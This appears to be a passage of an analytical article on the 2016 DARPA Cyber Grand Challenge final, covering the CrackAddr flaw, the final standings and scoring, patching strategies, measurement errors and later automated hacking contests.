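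The flaw became public in 2003. In 2011, the security researcher Thomas Dullien presented a simplified version as an example of a flaw that static analysis tools could not detect. It is hard to detect because the marker's position depends on the entire sequence of characters so far, and the number of possible sequences grows too quickly for a tool to track them all. By the time of the contest, some tools could find the flaw in Dullien's version but not in the original. The contest's version followed the original closely, with some added complexity and different characters in place of the brackets. A machine also could not protect it by rejecting every long address, because some legitimate requests were long.

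The archive shows that only Mechanical Phish successfully attacked the CrackAddr service, although Kerner's *DARPA's Machine Challenge Solves CrackAddr Puzzle* credits Mayhem with helping to solve the problem. The service was in play from round 33 to round 47. Lunge Technology lists attacks on it by Mayhem, Rubeus and Jima in every round from 34 onwards, all of which failed. Many of these may have been decoys or generic attacks, so they do not show that those systems were close to finding the flaw. Mechanical Phish's attack first ran in round 46, a little over an hour after the service appeared, and broke into four rivals' copies. In round 47 it broke into five and failed only against Crspy's.

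The machine found and proved the flaw without human help, but it may not have overcome the difficulty Dullien had described. Mechanical Phish also used a fuzzer, which does not need to track the marker. It only has to try an input with enough brackets in the right order and detect the crash.

Mechanical Phish scored 3,301 points in round 47, the highest score by any system in any round. The crackaddr attack supplied only about 167 of those points, and it had supplied about 133 in round 46. The scoring gave no extra credit for exploiting a difficult flaw, and the service left the game after two rounds of successful attacks.

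## Final standings, prizes and what the ranking measured

When play ended, Mayhem was first, Xandra second and Mechanical Phish third. DARPA named them "presumptive" winners that night and expected to confirm all three by morning. Price and colleagues explain that the designers built the game so that rerunning a round with the same inputs would give the same scores. A separate verification team could therefore repeat the attacks and compare the results with the scoreboard.

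At the ceremony on 5 August, DARPA confirmed first and second place but not third. According to its event log, this was because of a discrepancy in the results for the third- and fourth-placed systems, Mechanical Phish and Rubeus. Attacks on five services had failed every time in the contest but succeeded every time in the verification team's reruns. The referees were investigating shortly after 7 am. They checked their own results in four ways, including re-creating a round, and by 9:15 am they were satisfied that the attacks should have failed. A bug in the verification team's software had sometimes made it test attacks against the wrong programs. Repeating the tests for the two systems would take 16 hours.

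On 6 August the verification team found a second bug and another, smaller discrepancy. It finished at about 11:30 that night, and DARPA awarded third place to Mechanical Phish on 7 August.

The delay was justified, because only 2,693 points separated Mechanical Phish from Rubeus and there was no prize for fourth place. Another 21 successful attacks by Rubeus on Mechanical Phish, worth up to 133 points each, could have reversed the order. The disputed attacks covered about 50 rounds, counting each service separately, but the log does not show which systems launched them.

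### The standings

The attack and defence counts in this table come from Team Shellphish.

| Rank | System | Points | Prize | Rivals' services it broke into | Own services rivals broke into |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mayhem | 270,042 | $2,000,000 | 11 | 16 |
| 2 | Xandra | 262,036 | $1,000,000 | 4 | 14 |
| 3 | Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | $750,000 | 15 | 12 |
| 4 | Rubeus | 251,759 | – | 6 | 15 |
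| 5 | Galactica | 247,534 | – | 9 | 16 |
| 6 | Jima | 246,437 | – | 2 | 18 |
| 7 | Crspy | 236,248 | – | 6 | 17 |

Crspy finished 12.5% below Mayhem. A published figure of under 11% is wrong.

Mayhem earned 47% of the theoretical maximum of 568,800 points calculated by fuzyll (2016). No machine could have reached that maximum, if only because no attack could run in round 0. Half the maximum, 284,400 points, is a more useful benchmark because a machine would have earned it by leaving every service alone, provided no rival ever broke in. All seven systems scored less than that.

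### Why the best attacker came third

Mechanical Phish broke into the most services and had the fewest of its own broken into. It also captured the most flags, 402 compared with Mayhem's 187. Galactica captured 392 but finished fifth, only 1,097 points ahead of Jima, which captured 22.

Mechanical Phish's 402 flags added at most 33 points each, so together they added at most 13,400, or about 5% of its total. Rivals broke into its services 68 times, counting each service once per round, and it lost roughly 100 points each time. Adding 13,400 to 284,400 and subtracting about 6,800 for the break-ins gives about 291,000 points. Mechanical Phish scored 254,452, so it lost about 36,500 points to poor availability, mainly because its patches took services down, slowed them or broke them.

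By the same calculation, Mayhem, which was broken into 160 times, lost only about 4,600 points to poor availability. The figures are approximate because the scoring multiplied its factors, but the difference is large. On attack and defence alone, Mechanical Phish would have beaten Mayhem by about 16,000 points.

In GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, Xandra's makers attributed its second place to "good defense, good availability, and average offense." They thought their attacks did well because Xandra found them quickly. Xandra broke into only four services but captured 214 flags, which fits that explanation, since an early attack could score for many rounds. Rivals broke into Xandra's services 61 times, the fewest for any system.

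Mechanical Phish patched so much because Team Shellphish expected more services to be exploited. In the qualifier, machines had crashed about 70% of the programs, and the team assumed that a similar share of services would be exploited in the final. The actual figure was 20 of 82, or 24%. According to *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), the team was still choosing between two policies a few hours before the start. It could patch every service, or it could patch a service only once Mechanical Phish had its own attack on it, since rivals had probably found the same flaw. The team chose to patch everything because its patches seemed to be effective and to add little overhead.

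Tests on the qualifier's programs had supported that confidence, because fewer than 2% of the patches broke a program or slowed it too much. In the final, Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 services and withdrew 17 of them, ten because the program seemed broken and seven because it ran too slowly. It submitted 107 patches in all, one fewer than Galactica, and its makers estimated that it lost about 17,000 points to downtime alone.

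Other teams had different patching policies. Price and colleagues describe an unnamed system that generally patched a service only after signs of a break-in. It then kept patches that had reduced availability to zero, because its makers had at the last minute removed the code for dealing with them. Another system patched about half its services whether or not anyone had attacked them. The organisers concluded that patching in response to successful attacks would have scored better. Team Shellphish agreed in principle but had thought such attacks too hard to detect, because a crash did not necessarily mean a successful attack and it was difficult to replay the incoming traffic to check.

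After the event, Team Shellphish recalculated their score under other policies:

- **No patching:** 267,065 points, enough for second place and another $250,000. They assumed that once an attack on a service had worked against anyone, it would work against Mechanical Phish for as long as the service stayed in the game.
- **Patching only after attacking:** 271,506 points, enough for first place and another $1.25 million. For these patches, they used the performance measurements from the final itself.

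Shoshitaishvili and colleagues wrote that the decision to patch everything "cost us the victory", but this is less certain than the recalculation suggests. Mechanical Phish would have won by 1,464 points (Team Shellphish give the margin as over 1,500) if its rivals' scores had stayed the same. With fewer patches to overcome, however, Mayhem might have captured more flags from Mechanical Phish, and 44 more at full value would have erased the margin. The case for second place is stronger, because Xandra would have needed about 150 more flags to stay ahead and had attacks for only four services. Team Shellphish called the exercise "all fantasy" and pointed out that Mayhem might have dominated if it had not broken down.

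### A machine that did nothing

Fuzyll estimated that an entry that connected to the game but never patched or attacked would have scored 258,500 points, and Team Shellphish put the figure at 255,678. Either score would have won third place and $750,000.

Both estimates assume that an attack that worked against any competitor would also have worked against the idle machine, but they differ in how long they count a service as broken. Fuzyll counted it only in rounds when an attack on it succeeded somewhere. If every targeted rival patched and the attack stopped working, the idle machine went back to earning 200 points. Team Shellphish counted the service as broken from the first successful attack until it left the game. Their assumption is more realistic, because an unpatched program stays vulnerable and attackers faced no penalty for continuing. It lowers the estimate by 2,822 points, as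 much as about 28 more rounds of one broken service would.

Neither estimate includes attacks that would have worked only on the idle machine. A system might have held an attack back because all its rivals had patched, or launched it too late to succeed against any of them. Fuzyll suggested rerunning every submitted attack to settle the matter, but did not have time. Team Shellphish doubted that rivals had held back many attacks, because Mayhem patched only ten services. Anyone with a working attack on one of the other 72 still had at least one unpatched target.

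That is a good answer, but the idle machine would have held third place only by a small margin. In Team Shellphish's estimate, it would have fallen behind Mechanical Phish if one service had been broken for another 13 rounds. In fuzyll's estimate, that would have taken another 41 rounds. Neither estimate includes the extra points rivals could have earned by attacking such an easy target. An idle machine would probably have finished third or fourth.

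Fuzyll attributed the result to the difficulty of the problem and the incompleteness of the machines rather than to the rules, and expected it to matter less as the machines improved. General defences against memory errors already existed, whereas the contest was meant to produce machines that understood a flaw well enough to both prove and repair it, so it made sense to reward those that did both.

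Iannacone and Bridges (2019) surveyed ways of measuring security in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*. They used the idle machine as a warning that reducing security to one number can reward bad practice, but allowed that the score might have been right if automated patching still did too much damage to be worth using.

The rules probably mattered more than fuzyll acknowledged. If the referees had kept using the service authors' attacks, as they did in the qualifier, and run them in every round, an idle machine would have earned 100 points per service per round, or 142,200 in total. Mayhem, which left most services unpatched, would also have lost many points. Price and colleagues later thought that these attacks might also have helped the machines show the patching ability they had demonstrated in the qualifier.

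### Errors in the availability score

Availability scores also varied for reasons other than patching. No patch could be running in a service's first round, so all seven systems should have had the same availability score in that round. Team Shellphish found that average first-round scores ranged from 0.9985 for Jima to 0.9824 for Mechanical Phish, a difference of 1.6 percentage points. The team calculated that swapping the luckiest and unluckiest teams' measurements would change the gap between them by 3.2%, more than the 2.9% between second and third place.

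However, the error probably did not change the ranking. Dividing each system's total by its first-round average leaves all seven in the same order and widens Mechanical Phish's lead over Rubeus to about 5,100 points. The error matters more for the idle machine. Using Mechanical Phish's average throughout lowers fuzyll's estimate of the idle machine's score to about 253,950 points, just behind Mechanical Phish.

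Some of the difference may have come from server overload rather than error. Mechanical Phish and Rubeus had the two lowest averages, and both had overloaded their own servers in the middle of the game. A new service that arrived during an overload could have run slowly before anyone patched it.

Another likely source of variation was wall-clock time, the total time elapsed rather than the time a processor spends on a program. The organisers used it to measure how much traffic filters slowed a service. Small delays in the network or the operating system had a large effect on the measurements for programs that finished quickly. Price and colleagues got repeatable measurements only after moving the contest's own computers to the FreeBSD operating system and tuning it carefully. They advise future organisers not to use wall-clock time.

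The organizers also regretted not telling the teams exactly which processor activity they would count when measuring performance. They had kept this secret to prevent anyone from exploiting the scoring, but some teams guessed wrong and designed their patches around the wrong measurement. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues thought that secrecy made sense in a contest where people could adapt during play, but the machines had to rely on the assumptions their makers had built in.

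The availability score also failed to favour patches aimed at a particular flaw. The services were so small that one extra page of memory could reduce the score to zero. To give patches more room, the organisers had padded each program with a PDF file and code that read through it. Teams learned to remove both and use the savings for general defences. Mechanical Phish, for example, hardened every program with the same techniques, without using any knowledge of its flaws. Many patched services used less memory or processor time than the originals. Price and colleagues concluded that performance limits alone could not make teams write targeted patches for small programs.

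### Two later contests

From 5 to 7 August, Mayhem played against 14 human teams in DEF CON's capture-the-flag final, which used the same game format. Walker had predicted that any result better than last place "would be shocking". Mayhem came last with 72,047 points, according to Legitimate Business Syndicate's official results, *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016). The team just ahead of it scored 73,368, and the winning team, PPP, scored 113,555.

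The organisers corrected these scores after the event, because they had told some teams that attacks would be rerun in later rounds and then had not rerun them. They noted that Mayhem had been ahead of human teams many times during play. In ForAllSecure's *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, Mayhem's makers remembered it as second or third from last for much of the contest. They also said the comparison was not entirely fair because of technical problems. The contest suited people better because it used about a dozen programs, which were harder than most of those in DARPA's final.

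Shellphish's human team came tenth with 78,044 points and used Mechanical Phish as an assistant. The machine started its own search from inputs the human players had tried. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that it found more than half of the combined team's flaws this way.

In the 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a comparable contest for machines, seven systems spent about 143 hours looking for flaws in real open-source software and repairing them, with the help of large language models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, attribute most of the gap in scores to system stability. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, the runner-up scored 219.4, and the last-placed team scored 9.6 after its central scheduling computer ran out of memory. The second- and third-placed systems both stopped making much progress partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte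 of disk space, and penalties for inaccurate submissions decided their order. A breakdown hurt a system's score much more than in 2016, because systems earned points only for work they submitted, whereas Mayhem had gone on earning about 2,700 points a round after its attacks stopped.
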